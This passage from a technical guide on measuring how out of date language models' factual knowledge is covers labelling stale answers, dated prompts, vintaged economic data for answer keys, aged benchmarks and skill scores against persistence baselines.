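B is a stale answer from the model with the 2022 cutoff, because B was still the coach then, but a recall error from the model with the 2024 cutoff, because C had already taken over. Only the obsolete-current label corresponds to a stale answer. If the older model answers C, it may be a lucky guess, but several such answers suggest that the model's knowledge extends past its supposed cutoff.

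Answers outside the five labels make up 54% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 3,511 answers and 78% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. Most are wrong answers about facts that hadn't changed. A study of staleness has to count them because they show how often a model errs for reasons other than outdated knowledge.

A fact should count as changed only if it changed between the model's cutoff and the date in the question. Suppose Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose cutoff is September 2022, says that Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in 2014. The right answer is Tom Corbett, who left office in January 2015, so the change of governor since the cutoff didn't cause the error. Elbadry and colleagues' labelling procedure correctly treats a fact as changed only if the person who is the right answer took office after the cutoff.

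### Names that the record doesn't contain

Some answers that look like confabulations name a real holder who is missing from the record or whose name the matching software failed to match. Elbadry and colleagues' program looks for the exact name, then its distinctive words, then the surname, and counts an ambiguous match as no match.

If the person missing from the list of holders left before the cutoff, scoring the answer as a confabulation doesn't affect the staleness count, because stale recall and confabulation are both recall errors. If the missing person was the holder at the cutoff, a stale answer is wrongly counted as a confabulation. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 864 confabulations and 165 obsolete-current answers. If only 5% of the confabulations named the holder at the cutoff, the number of stale answers would rise by about a quarter, to 208. Checking a random sample of unmatched answers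 by hand gives an estimate of this error.

Answers that contain two names need a separate label. When Phan and Nguyen added a date to the question, 72% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers were explanations that named the old province first and ended on the new one. Their program labelled each answer by the name that came first. When they labelled a sample by hand, without seeing the program's labels, they judged that about a third of the answers it had classed as old-first settled on the new province.

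### No date, today's date and an as-of date

The same fact can go into a prompt in several ways, and each tests something different:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" | The answer a user gets by default |
| The same question, with today's date in the system prompt | Whether the model allows for the time since its training |
| "As of September 30, 2022, who is the governor?" | Recall at the boundary |
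| "As of June 30, 2024, who is the governor?" | The forecast for a stated date |

Asking both as-of questions separates staleness from poor recall. If the model names Wolf both times, it recalled the 2022 answer correctly but forecast the later one wrongly. If it also gets the 2022 question wrong, outdated knowledge alone doesn't explain the later error. An undated question can't make this distinction, but it is closest to what people type.

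In the Vietnamese study, Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models. Twenty knew about the reform, meaning that they named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question contained no date, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised six models to 100%. The old province was already wrong when these models' knowledge ended, so naming it is a recall error, even though the weights contained the right answer. An undated test would have made the models' knowledge seem to end earlier than it did.

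Putting today's date in the system prompt helped much less. With reasoning (written working before the answer) switched off, ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. For GPT-6, replacing the system-prompt date with an "as of" date in the question cut that share by 74 percentage points. With reasoning switched on, an "as of" date in the question eliminated such answers for seven of eight models. Offering a tool that looks up the date did little, because five of six models never used it when reasoning was off.

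These comparisons used 80 addresses and one run per prompt, and the researchers planned them after seeing the main results. An address that names an abolished district may lead a model to answer from the old map, which seems to explain some of the results but not all. When the question used a ward's new name, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly gave the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

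Some providers add the current date to prompts without telling the user, so a prompt that appears to have no date may still contain one. Phan and Nguyen found that GPT-5.5, accessed through a reseller, gave the current date in all seven of their checks. A tester can check for this by asking the service for the date several times before describing a test as undated.

### A model can repeat a date without using it

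A correct answer to "What year is it?" doesn't show that the date affects anything else. As described earlier, the small model that van Adrichem and colleagues tested nearly always repeated the year in its system prompt, but its verb tenses almost never changed to match. The pattern held for ten of the 12 models in a wider comparison. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, always repeated the year but shifted its verb tenses to match only 1.1% of the time. The two exceptions were Gemma3-4B, whose verb tenses matched the target year more often than the year it gave did (40% versus 23%), and Qwen3.5-2B, whose two rates were almost equal (36.2% and 34.5%).

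The researchers didn't test whether stating a year changes factual answers, so their results can't explain the Vietnamese ones. Their results do show that asking a model for the year is a poor way to check whether a prompt has worked. It is better to ask about a fact that changed shortly before the boundary, which the model should get right if it is using the date.

Getting a model to answer as if it were an earlier date is harder still. An evaluator can fairly ask who held an office in 2019, but telling a model to pretend that it is 2019 doesn't remove what it learned later, as FinDendro showed. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) also found limits to such instructions. According to Phan and Nguyen, models without reasoning suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on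 recall work better than asking for a direct answer, with the largest gains on questions involving such causally related knowledge.

### Answers that flip when the date changes

Changing the date in a prompt also changes answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured this on six open models. They used four standard tests whose right answers don't depend on the date, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and writing code. Each model answered 96 questions from each test under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. They kept everything else fixed, so rerunning the same date reproduced every answer exactly.

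Changing from one date to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so accuracy typically moved by 2.3 percentage points. No date in this range caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy for any model, although 96 questions are too few to rule out small losses. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once.

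The researchers then searched all years for the dates that lowered accuracy the most. Two Llama models lost significant accuracy, up to 36.5 points for a date in 3846, while the other four models did not. Many of the smaller Llama model's new errors were refusals, which often cited a problem with the date. These dates would never appear in normal use, but a test that sets the date decades ahead to study long lead times might trigger the same behaviour.

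In a test of 200 facts, a flip rate of 6.6% means about 13 answers would switch between two dates for no meaningful reason. If adding today's date corrects only a few answers, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is using the date. The evidence is stronger if the corrections are mostly to facts that have changed and the answers to the controls stay the same. Zahran and colleagues found that none of 11 widely used evaluation systems fixes the date by default. They recommend fixing the date, logging it and reporting it with the results.

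### Asking for probabilities

If a model answers with a single name, an evaluator can't tell how much probability it assigns to a change. The evaluator can instead ask for probabilities over a short list of candidates plus "someone else". For a model whose knowledge stops in September 2022, the prompt might be: "Give the probability that each of these is governor of Pennsylvania on June 30, 2024: Tom Wolf, Josh Shapiro, Doug Mastriano, someone else. The numbers must add up to 100." A sensible reply would be 2, 55, 35 and 8.

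The list should contain whoever held the post at the cutoff date and any likely successors named in sources from before then. Shapiro and Mastriano qualify because they were already the main candidates. For the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Luis Enrique belongs under "someone else". He was coaching Spain in September 2022, so listing him would use hindsight and give the model a hint. A model that gives "someone else" a high probability has made a good forecast without knowing who the coach would be.

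Showing the model a list of candidate answers can affect its answer. Phan and Nguyen cite an earlier benchmark, evolveQA, in which models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words. The evaluator should therefore ask the open question first, in a separate conversation, and shuffle the candidates each time. If the model's numbers add up to slightly more or less than 100, the evaluator can rescale them by dividing each by the total. If the total is far from 100, the reply should count as a failed response.

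The evaluator can also get a probability in two other ways. With an open model, they can read the probability of each option's letter. With any model, they can ask the question 20 times and count the answers. If Wolf appears 13 times, the estimate is 65%, with a standard error of about 11 points. But repetition measures how consistent the model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. In DyKnow, GPT-4 gave the same answer to all three wordings for 94% of the facts, but only 77% of its answers were correct. Stated probabilities can also mislead, since GPT-5 was often right about facts it reported as unknown. The evaluator needs to check the probabilities from any of these methods against what happened.

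### Recording refusals

How to score a model that declines to answer depends on the question. EvolveBench includes dates with no possible answer, such as one in 2050 or one before a company existed, and counts "Unknown" as correct for them. GPT-4o gave that answer for 99% of the future dates and Llama3-8B for 2%. For a date a few months after the boundary, "Unknown" is less helpful, because most facts will not have changed and the model could have given a good forecast.

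Many replies combine a refusal with an answer, such as "I can't be certain, but Tom Wolf was governor as of my last update." Elbadry and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it contains no name on record, so they would score this one as "Wolf." That is reasonable for measuring what the model remembers, but it would penalize a true statement if used to measure what the model told the user. The evaluator should separately record which names the reply contains, whether it gives a date for them, and whether it declines to commit.

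Empty and cut-off replies need their own category because they usually come from a technical fault. Phan and Nguyen discarded any run with more than 20% empty replies. Three models exceeded this limit, although two of them had answered enough questions correctly to pass the knowledge test.

If a model declines 40 of 200 questions and gets 120 of the other 160 right, its accuracy is 75% on the questions it answers and 60% overall. Both figures belong in the results because a model can raise the first by declining difficult questions. The evaluator can then ask for probabilities on the 40 it declined, which turns many of the refusals into forecasts that can be scored.

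## Fixing the answer key with dated versions of the data

A question can have several right answers, depending on the date of the source the evaluator checks. Statistical agencies publish an early estimate of an economic figure and then revise it for years, so a model may repeat the figure it learned while the answer key holds a newer one. Economists faced this problem long before language models existed and solved it by keeping every dated version of the data, which also works for answer keys.

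### Figures that change after publication

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) describes how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated a closely related measure, gross national product, between 1975 and 1982. The bureau published its first detailed estimate about 15 days after a quarter ended, when it had only two months of the quarter's data for most kinds of investment and for trade. It revised the estimate 45 and 75 days after the quarter ended, and again each July for about three years. Roughly every five years, a benchmark revision added new census results and changed definitions.

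The question "How fast did the US economy grow in early 1977?" is an extreme case, with at least ten official answers over the years. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2001) lists the official annual growth rates of real output (output adjusted for inflation) for the first quarter of that year. The rate started at 5.2% in May 1977, rose to 7.5% three months later and to 9.6% by February 1981, then fell to 5.6% in February 1986 and 5.0% in May 2000.

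A revision can also come decades later. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2008) tracks revisions to US consumer spending growth for the second quarter of 1973, which the government first estimated at 0.8%. Three years later the official figure was negative, and it changed again in December 2003.

### Reading a table of vintages

A *vintage* is a data set exactly as it stood on a given past date. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe a public collection of vintages they built at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It has one vintage per quarter from November 1965 onward, each containing the data a forecaster could have looked up on the 15th of the quarter's middle month. Students typed in most of the numbers from old publications. Working out when each figure had come out was harder, because the publications did not always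 date their revisions. The Philadelphia Fed now updates the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* monthly and includes separate files of first, second and third releases.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a similar archive called ALFRED, which has kept old versions of the bank's FRED database since 2006, according to The FRED Blog's *ALFRED at 15*. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED® versus ALFRED®* explains that FRED is for users who want the most accurate figure available today, while ALFRED is for those who want the figure people had on a chosen past date.

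The table below, taken from Croushore's survey, gives US real output in billions of dollars at constant prices. Each column is a vintage.

| Quarter measured | Nov 1965 | Feb 1966 | May 1966 | Nov 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 Q3 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
| 1965 Q4 | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
| 1966 Q1 | – | – | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

Each column contains all the figures published by one date. In November 1965, the latest figure was 609.1, for the third quarter, and the fourth quarter had no figure yet. Each row shows how the estimate for one quarter was revised. The estimate for the third quarter of 1965, for example, rose from 609.1 to 613.0 within three months. The diagonal (609.1, 621.7, 633.8) contains the *first release* for each quarter, the value the agency published before any revision.

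The large jump in the last column comes mainly from a change in the base year, the year whose prices the agency uses to value output. Growth rates avoid this problem. For the fourth quarter of 1965, the February 1966 column gives

(621.7 ÷ 613.0)⁴ − 1 = 5.8% a year.

The same calculation gives 7.6% in the May 1966 column and 10.0% in the November 2007 column. Both figures in the calculation have to come from the same column. Using 621.7 with the 609.1 on the diagonal gives 8.5%, a rate that appears in no vintage, because the agency had already replaced 609.1 by the time it published 621.7.

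Office-holders and company headquarters fit into the same kind of table. When Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania, the new fact belonged in a later row. When a volunteer corrects Wikidata's entry for where Roku had its headquarters in 2020, the existing row gets a new value, because the correction doesn't reflect a change in the world. Only a real change, such as a new governor, can make a model's answer outdated. Without dates in the answer key, a scorer can't tell real changes from corrections.

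### News and noise

Mankiw and Shapiro consider two explanations for revisions. Under the first, the first release is the best possible forecast of the final figure, and the revision adds *news*, information that arrived later:

final figure = first release + news, where the news is unrelated to the first release.

Under the other explanation, the first release is a faulty measurement, and the revision removes *noise*:

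first release = final figure + noise, where the noise is unrelated to the final figure.

Whether a revision is news or noise depends on how the agency makes its estimate. In an example from Croushore, an agency's incomplete survey puts growth at 1.2%. If the agency publishes that number, the sampling error becomes noise. The agency could instead average the survey figure with a 2.5% estimate from employment and productivity and a 0.8% rise in incomes, and publish 1.5%. If that average is the best forecast the agency can make, any later revision is news.

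The two explanations predict different patterns in the data. Under noise, a first release that is too high tends to come down later, so the revision correlates with the first release. Under news it doesn't, and the revised figures vary more than the early ones because a good forecast is smoother than what it predicts. Mankiw and Shapiro checked 29 quarters and found the news pattern. The revisions were also large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between the 15-day estimate of real growth and the final one. The news pattern doesn't hold for every series. Croushore's survey cites evidence of noise in the US money supply and in most components of British GDP, and later work that found some US revisions predictable.

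The difference matters because it determines which key makes a forecast look worse. For a forecast made before the first release, the mean squared errors are related as follows:

- News: error against the final figure = error against the first release + variance of the revisions.
- Noise: error against the first release = error against the final figure + variance of the revisions.

The noise rule also assumes that the forecast doesn't anticipate the agency's measurement errors. Suppose a model's typical error against first releases is 2.0 points and the revisions are news with a standard deviation of 2.2. Its typical error against the final figures is then √(2.0² + 2.2²), or about 3.0 points. The extra point comes entirely from information nobody had when the model made its forecast.

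The rules also help to detect *look-ahead leakage*, which occurs when a model tested on a past date uses information from after that date. If revisions are news, a real forecast should do worse against the final figures than against the earlier ones, so a model that does better against the final figures was probably trained on the revisions. If revisions are noise, a real forecast also does better against the final figures, so the comparison can't be used to detect leakage.

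### How the latest data can flatter a forecast

Stark and Croushore tested a simple model that predicts next quarter's figure from the previous four. They ran it on the vintage available at each date from 1965 to 1999 and scored it against the last vintage before a benchmark revision. Then they repeated the test using the August 1999 vintage both to make the forecasts and to score them. For inflation, the root mean squared error was 1.73 points with the real-time vintages and 1.35 with the August 1999 vintage. For output growth, the errors were 3.61 and 3.63.

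The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary analyst, Frank Forecaster. Frank reads that an established model had a typical error of 1.90 points for inflation from 1975 to 1979. He builds his own model, tests it on the latest data, gets an error of 1.53 and concludes that his is better. He later discovers that the two models are identical and that only the vintage of the data differed.

In that test, both the data behind the forecasts and the answer key changed. Croushore and Stark's other paper separates the two effects for forecasts of output growth over the next year. Forecasts made with real-time data had a typical error of 2.38 points when scored against the August 1999 vintage, and 2.67 when scored against the figures available a year after the forecast period. That difference of 0.29 is about ten times the effect of giving the forecasting model revised data instead of real-time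 data, which changed the error by only 0.02 or 0.03.

Evaluators can easily make a similar mistake with language models by scoring a model's old forecasts against today's figures, then comparing its errors with professional forecasters' errors against first releases. This unfair comparison could favour either side, depending on whether the revisions are news or noise and whether the model has seen them.

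### Three keys for one question

ALFRED's download format is a good pattern for a test item. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Download Data Help*, each record can contain the period a figure describes, the value, and the first and last dates on which that value was the latest available. The last date stays blank while the value is current. A test item likewise needs the period its answer refers to, the answer's publication date and the date of any revision.

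Information is often published at a different time from the period it describes. The US central bank publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings about three weeks after each meeting, so they can't be in the training data of a model whose cutoff is a week after the meeting. Information can also be published before the period it describes. A model with a December 2022 cutoff could name Pennsylvania's next governor without predicting the result, because the election was in November.

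These dates let the evaluator build three answer keys. Suppose a model's knowledge stops in mid-May 1977, the question asks for the official growth rate for the first quarter of 1977 as it stood in mid-August 1978, and the evaluator marks the answer in May 2000.

| Key | Right answer | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the boundary | 5.2% | Recall of what the model could have learned |
| Known on the question date | 7.3% | Whether the user got the best answer available that day |
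| Accepted now | 5.0% | Closeness to the truth as people now understand it |

If the model answers 5.2%, its recall is perfect, but its answer is 2.1 points off the figure available on the question date and only 0.2 points off the figure accepted now. The agency revised its estimate away from the model's answer and later back toward it, though nothing about the economy of early 1977 had changed. An evaluator should therefore count errors caused by revisions separately from staleness loss.

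The first two keys are enough to tell a stale answer about an office-holder from a recall error. When the keys for a number differ clearly, an answer that matches only the currently accepted figure is a sign of look-ahead leakage.

The best source for each answer key depends on the kind of fact. For office-holders and headquarters, later edits mostly fill gaps and correct mistakes, so the current record, with its start and end dates, is usually the best guide to who held a post on the question date. An old snapshot, such as the December 2023 copy of Wikidata used for DyKnow, is the better guide to what a reader could have looked up at the time. For a statistic whose revisions reflect new information, the first release, which FinDendro uses, is a fairer target for a forecast.

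### A model that blends the vintages

A model's answer can be a mixture of the three keys and match none of them. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web search. They asked it for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers for each quarter.

For the 2010s, the model's typical error against the revised data was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. It followed booms and recessions but missed many quarterly swings. For most series, the errors roughly doubled as the model's April 2024 cutoff approached, perhaps because less text about those months existed when training ended. The model also gave figures for quarters as late as 2027, which were implicit forecasts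 and continued smoothly from the cutoff.

To test for blending, Crane and colleagues asked for GDP growth in two ways. One prompt requested the fully revised value and the other the first release. They then looked for the weighted average of the two published series that best matched the model's answers for 1980–2019:

| Figure requested | Weight on first release | Weight on revised value |
|---|---|---|
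| Fully revised value | 41% | 59% |
| First release | 66% | 34% |

Suppose a quarter's first release was 2% and its revised value is 4%. These weights imply answers of about 3.2% to the first prompt and 2.7% to the second. The wording moves the answer in the right direction, but the government published neither number. The researchers' explanation is that much of the text about GDP has no clear date, so training can't always link a number to its vintage.

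A right-or-wrong score would treat both blended answers the same as an invented figure. Recording each answer's distance from each key keeps more information. The score also depends on which figure the evaluator requests. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.55 points for first releases and 1.07 for revised values, each scored against the matching key. The model may have recalled first releases better because news coverage concentrates on them.

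Crane and colleagues also checked whether growth in the following quarter affected the model's answers. They told it to give the first release for a quarter without using any later data, and compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, meaning the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. A simple comparison found no link. After they controlled for recent growth and the forecasters' expectations, a one-point positive surprise went with an estimate about 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, excluding 2020. In the full sample, which includes 2020, the link disappeared. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right given how much depends on the added controls and on one year, and it is weaker than the evidence for blending.

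### Release dates the model gets wrong

A forecaster in the past could only use figures that were already published. Crane and colleagues tested whether the model could reproduce this limit. For every day in the 60 weeks starting on January 1, 2014, they told it to assume it was 5 p.m. on that day. They asked for the latest month with a published figure for each of 13 US indicators, ten times per indicator.

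On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure had not yet come out. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the problem fell on different days for different indicators. If the errors were independent, a rate of 1.7% per indicator would be enough to affect a fifth of all days. A test that uses many series will therefore contain unreleased data much more often than a check of any one series suggests.

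Most of these errors came in the last few days before a release. In January 2015, for example, the model placed the December jobs report about a week too early. The report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, but that month the government published it on January 9.

The opposite error, naming an old figure when a newer one was available, was more common overall. The model sometimes described this choice as "conservative" in its written reasoning. When the researchers told it to name a new release whenever it was at least 51% sure, its answers about construction spending improved. Its answers about consumer prices got worse because more of them were premature, though almost none were outdated. The instruction changed the balance between the two errors but didn't improve the model's memory of the dates.

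These results come from a single 2024 model, and the paper notes that another team found more accurate recall, possibly because it used a different model or prompts. Newer models may well recall release dates more accurately, but evaluators don't need to rely on this because ALFRED lists the actual dates.

### Nowcasts scored against first releases

A *nowcast* is an estimate of the current quarter's economic growth made before the official figure comes out. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses dated versions of the data to test whether language models improve nowcasts by remembering what happened. In the paper's system, a language model rates statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee on matters such as inflation risk, and a statistical model combines the ratings with monthly economic data.

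The researchers produced nowcasts for 150 month-ends covering 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, leaving out the second and third quarters of 2020. For each nowcast, they used a single vintage from the Philadelphia data set to exclude later revisions. They dated each document by when it was published, not when the meeting it described took place, and scored every nowcast against the first release.

They also needed a model that couldn't have been trained on the outcomes, so they used ChronoGPT, one of the families of small models trained only on text from before fixed dates. They gave each document to a version whose training text ended before the document's year. They measured the benefit of look-ahead leakage as the percentage by which another model's ratings reduced the typical error compared with ChronoGPT's.

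For GDP, that benefit ranged from −0.9% to +3.4% across eight models that could have seen later events. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test could reliably detect only benefits of about 9% to 13% or more, so it could have missed smaller amounts of leakage. Two unusual years also had a large influence on the results. All eight benefits were negative when 2021 was excluded, and none were negative when 2020 was excluded. The statistical model was also a weak starting point, since its GDP nowcasts without any text were no more accurate than the average of past growth rates.

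Results were clearer when Arunkumar and colleagues asked the models directly, with no document to read, whether first-release growth in a named quarter had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, which is 50% for random guessing. Seven modern open models scored between 66% and 83%. Models that couldn't have known most of the outcomes scored as high as 64%, apparently because their guesses happened to match periods of strong or weak growth.

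Six of the seven modern models beat the date-restricted ChronoGPT reader by a statistically significant margin. None clearly beat a ChronoGPT version trained on text up to 2024, so the test can't show that larger models memorize more than small ones. Evaluators should compare a model's score on past outcomes with the score, on the same questions, of a model trained only on text from before those outcomes, instead of using 50% as the baseline.

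### Benchmarks with expired answers

Many widely used tests of factual knowledge give each question a single answer with no date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five of these tests, released between 2017 and 2023. One asks for the world's most populous country and still gives China as the answer, although India has since overtaken it. A model that correctly answers "India" therefore loses a point.

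The researchers used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, which made up between 2% and 20% of each benchmark. They then searched the web for the current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025, and calculated three measures over these questions:

- *Dataset drift score*: the share of questions for which the benchmark's answer differs from the current one.
- *Evaluation misleading rate*: the share for which the model gives the current answer but the benchmark marks it wrong.
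- *Temporal alignment gap*: the share of the model's answers that match the current answer, minus the share that match the benchmark's.

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. Of its answers, 50 match the current answer and 45 match the benchmark's, including 35 that match both. The misleading rate is 15%, because the benchmark marks 15 correct answers as wrong. The gap is only +5 points, because the benchmark also marks ten outdated answers as correct. The gap can therefore be near zero even when there are many grading errors in both directions.

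The reported drift scores run from 24.19% for Natural Questions to 63.78% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with the other three benchmarks between 28% and 37%. The BoolQ score is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of the BoolQ questions, and the benchmark marked it wrong on 17.11%. If both figures come from the same run, the model matched both keys on the remaining 60.67%, so the keys agree at least that often and the drift can be at most about 39%. The BoolQ and Natural Questions scores also match another model's accuracy on the same two benchmarks to two decimal places, so a copying error seems likely.

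Even those scores are probably too high as measures of ageing. In a manual check of 105 web answers, about one in ten was wrong, so a benchmark with no outdated answers would appear to have drifted by roughly 10%. The scores also include any answer that was already wrong when the benchmark came out, and they cover only questions whose answers can change. Across all questions, the listed answer differs from the current one for about 7% in TruthfulQA and fewer than 1% in TriviaQA.

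The effect on scores for changeable facts is still substantial. The misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini was between 17% and 24% on every benchmark. Most of the other seven models, which were smaller or older, had lower rates, probably because they gave the current answer less often. An old answer key therefore tends to lower the scores of the best-informed models the most, which makes the differences between models look smaller.

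Outdated text in the question has a similar effect. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of the passages are old. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current key slightly more often than the benchmark's key, by 2.67 points. With the passage, they matched the benchmark's key more often, by 12.22 points. Part of that shift is appropriate, since a model should normally use a passage it is given. But evaluators have to date the passages as well as the answers.

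The most serious problem for measuring staleness is that an old answer key rewards outdated answers. If a benchmark's answers date from the same month as a model's boundary, a model that repeats them all gets full marks and a measured staleness loss of zero, however much the world has changed. Replacing the old answers with new ones would fix that score but destroy the boundary key, and the evaluator could no longer separate stale answers from recall errors. When an answer changes, the evaluator should keep the old one, enter the date it stopped being true, and add the new one as a separate record.

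## Scoring against a forecast of no change

A model's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 80% is excellent if half the facts have changed since the boundary, but poor if only one in fifty has. Weather forecasters have the same problem. The forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. Forecasters therefore compare each forecast with a simple one that anybody could have made.

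### The skill score

The comparison gives a *skill score*:

skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the reference forecast).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the reference scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0, with no lower limit. The error can be the share of wrong answers, the mean squared error or the Brier score, as long as both forecasts are scored on the same questions. According to EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, the reference is usually a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare.

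CAWCR's guide includes an invented year of daily rain forecasts. It rained on 105 of the 365 days, and the forecasts were right on 304 days, or 83%. Somebody who predicted "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71%. The forecasts made 61 errors and the constant prediction made 105, so the skill score is 1 − 61/105 = 0.42, which means the forecasts made 42% fewer errors than the constant prediction.

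### Persistence, climatology and their combination

Meteorologists mostly use persistence or *climatology* as the reference forecast. Climatology predicts the long-run average, often for a given place and time of year. Persistence works well over short periods because this afternoon's weather tends to resemble this morning's. Over longer periods, the latest observation becomes less informative and the average becomes the better guess. In the wind forecasts for 69 weather stations in *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)* (2021), persistence beat climatology during the first 24 hours, but climatology was about 3% better from 24 to 48 hours.

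The switch depends on the autocorrelation, r, which is the correlation between values separated by the forecast's lead time. If a series has a stable average and variance, the mean squared errors, as multiples of that variance, are:

- climatology: 1
- persistence: 2 × (1 − r)
- the best weighted average of the two: 1 − r².

Persistence therefore beats climatology only when r is above 0.5. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, give the weighted average as

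forecast = r × latest value + (1 − r) × long-run average.

If today's temperature is 20°C, the average is 15°C and r is 0.6, the forecast is 18°C. The table shows how the three errors compare as r falls.

| Autocorrelation | Climatology | Persistence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, concluded that forecasts should be scored against the combination. Forecasters generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. Researchers had shown some thirty years earlier that the combination is more accurate than either climatology or persistence alone, but this had little effect on how people scored forecasts. Murphy warned that adopting the combination would lower many published skill scores.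 At an autocorrelation of 0.5, for example, a forecast with an error of 0.60 has a skill score of 0.40 against either persistence or climatology, but only 0.20 against the combination.

### How a harder reference changed the verdict on El Niño

El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that changes weather around the world. After the very strong El Niño of 1997–98, *Science* ran a report headed "Models win big in forecasting El Niño". Landsea and Knaff (2000) compared twelve models that had forecast the event in real time with ENSO-CLIPER, a simple statistical baseline that combines climatology and persistence. ENSO-CLIPER uses current sea temperatures and their recent trend to predict how an El Niño would normally develop, based on data from 1950 to 1994.

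Most of the twelve models looked good against plain persistence, and only two had larger errors than persistence at any lead time. None of the twelve had a lower error than ENSO-CLIPER over the whole event at lead times of up to eight months. Three did better than ENSO-CLIPER at nine to fourteen months, the best of them by 23% and then 12%.

The favourable reports had also relied on forecasts of the event's start. A large physical model from the US weather service predicted the start six to eight months ahead with an error 31% lower than ENSO-CLIPER's. But at the same lead time, its forecasts of the event's end were too inaccurate to be useful by the paper's standard.

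The new verdict also calls for caution, because Landsea and Knaff had developed ENSO-CLIPER themselves and each lead time had only seven forecasts, all from one event. They also concede that a baseline that follows trends is arguably more than a mix of climatology and persistence. But their case against plain persistence doesn't depend on ENSO-CLIPER being ideal. Sea temperatures rose and fell so much that assuming no change was a very poor forecast, so beating it was little evidence of skill.

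### Three baselines for facts

For a number such as the inflation rate, an evaluator can use persistence, climatology and their combination directly. A governorship has no average holder, so the closest equivalent to climatology is the rate at which governors have been replaced in the past, which shows how much confidence to place in the last known name. This leads to three baselines, each using only information available at the measured boundary.

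The simplest reference forecast is *persistence from the boundary*, which repeats the answer key from the boundary date on every later date. The values have to come from the answer key and not from the model's memory, because the model's recall errors would make the reference easier to beat.

*Schedule-aware persistence* also allows for changes that were already on the calendar, such as the end of a term, an election or the date a new law takes effect. Solar forecasters have an equivalent. As Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2022), in *Omnivision forecasting*, explain, a "smart persistence" forecast assumes that the clouds stay the same but adjusts for the sun's predictable path:

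forecast = current sunlight × (clear-sky level at the later time ÷ clear-sky level now).

If a sensor measures 400 watts per square metre when a cloudless sky would give 500, and the cloudless level will be 600 in an hour, the forecast is 80 percent of 600, or 480. Plain persistence would predict 400 and would be wrong because it ignores the predictable rise in the cloudless level.

For an office with scheduled elections, the equivalent is

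probability of no change = exp(−rate of unscheduled departures × lead time) × chance of keeping the office at each scheduled date.

A governor barred from another term has no chance of keeping the office at the next handover. For a governor who can run again, the evaluator can use the past re-election rate. If a successor was already known at the cutoff, the baseline switches to that name on the handover date. Otherwise, the baseline may lower the probability of the old name but cannot supply the new one, so it does better on the Brier score but not on the number of right answers.

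The third baseline, *hazard-discounted persistence*, keeps the last known value but assigns it a probability of exp(−ρL), where ρ is the hazard rate and L is the lead time in years. This is analogous to combining climatology and persistence, because in both the latest value starts with full weight and gradually loses it. When a weather series has an autocorrelation that decays exponentially, the weight on its latest observation also decays exponentially.

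For a model whose knowledge stops at the end of September 2022, the three baselines give these probabilities that Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania, assuming an unscheduled departure rate of 0.02 per year and a hazard rate of 0.15:

| Baseline | End of December 2022 | End of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 100% | 100% |
| Schedule-aware | over 99% | 0% |
| Hazard-discounted | 96% | 77% |
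| What happened | Wolf still in office | Shapiro in office |

The constant hazard rate gives too low a probability before the scheduled handover and too high a probability after it.

### Estimating the hazard rate

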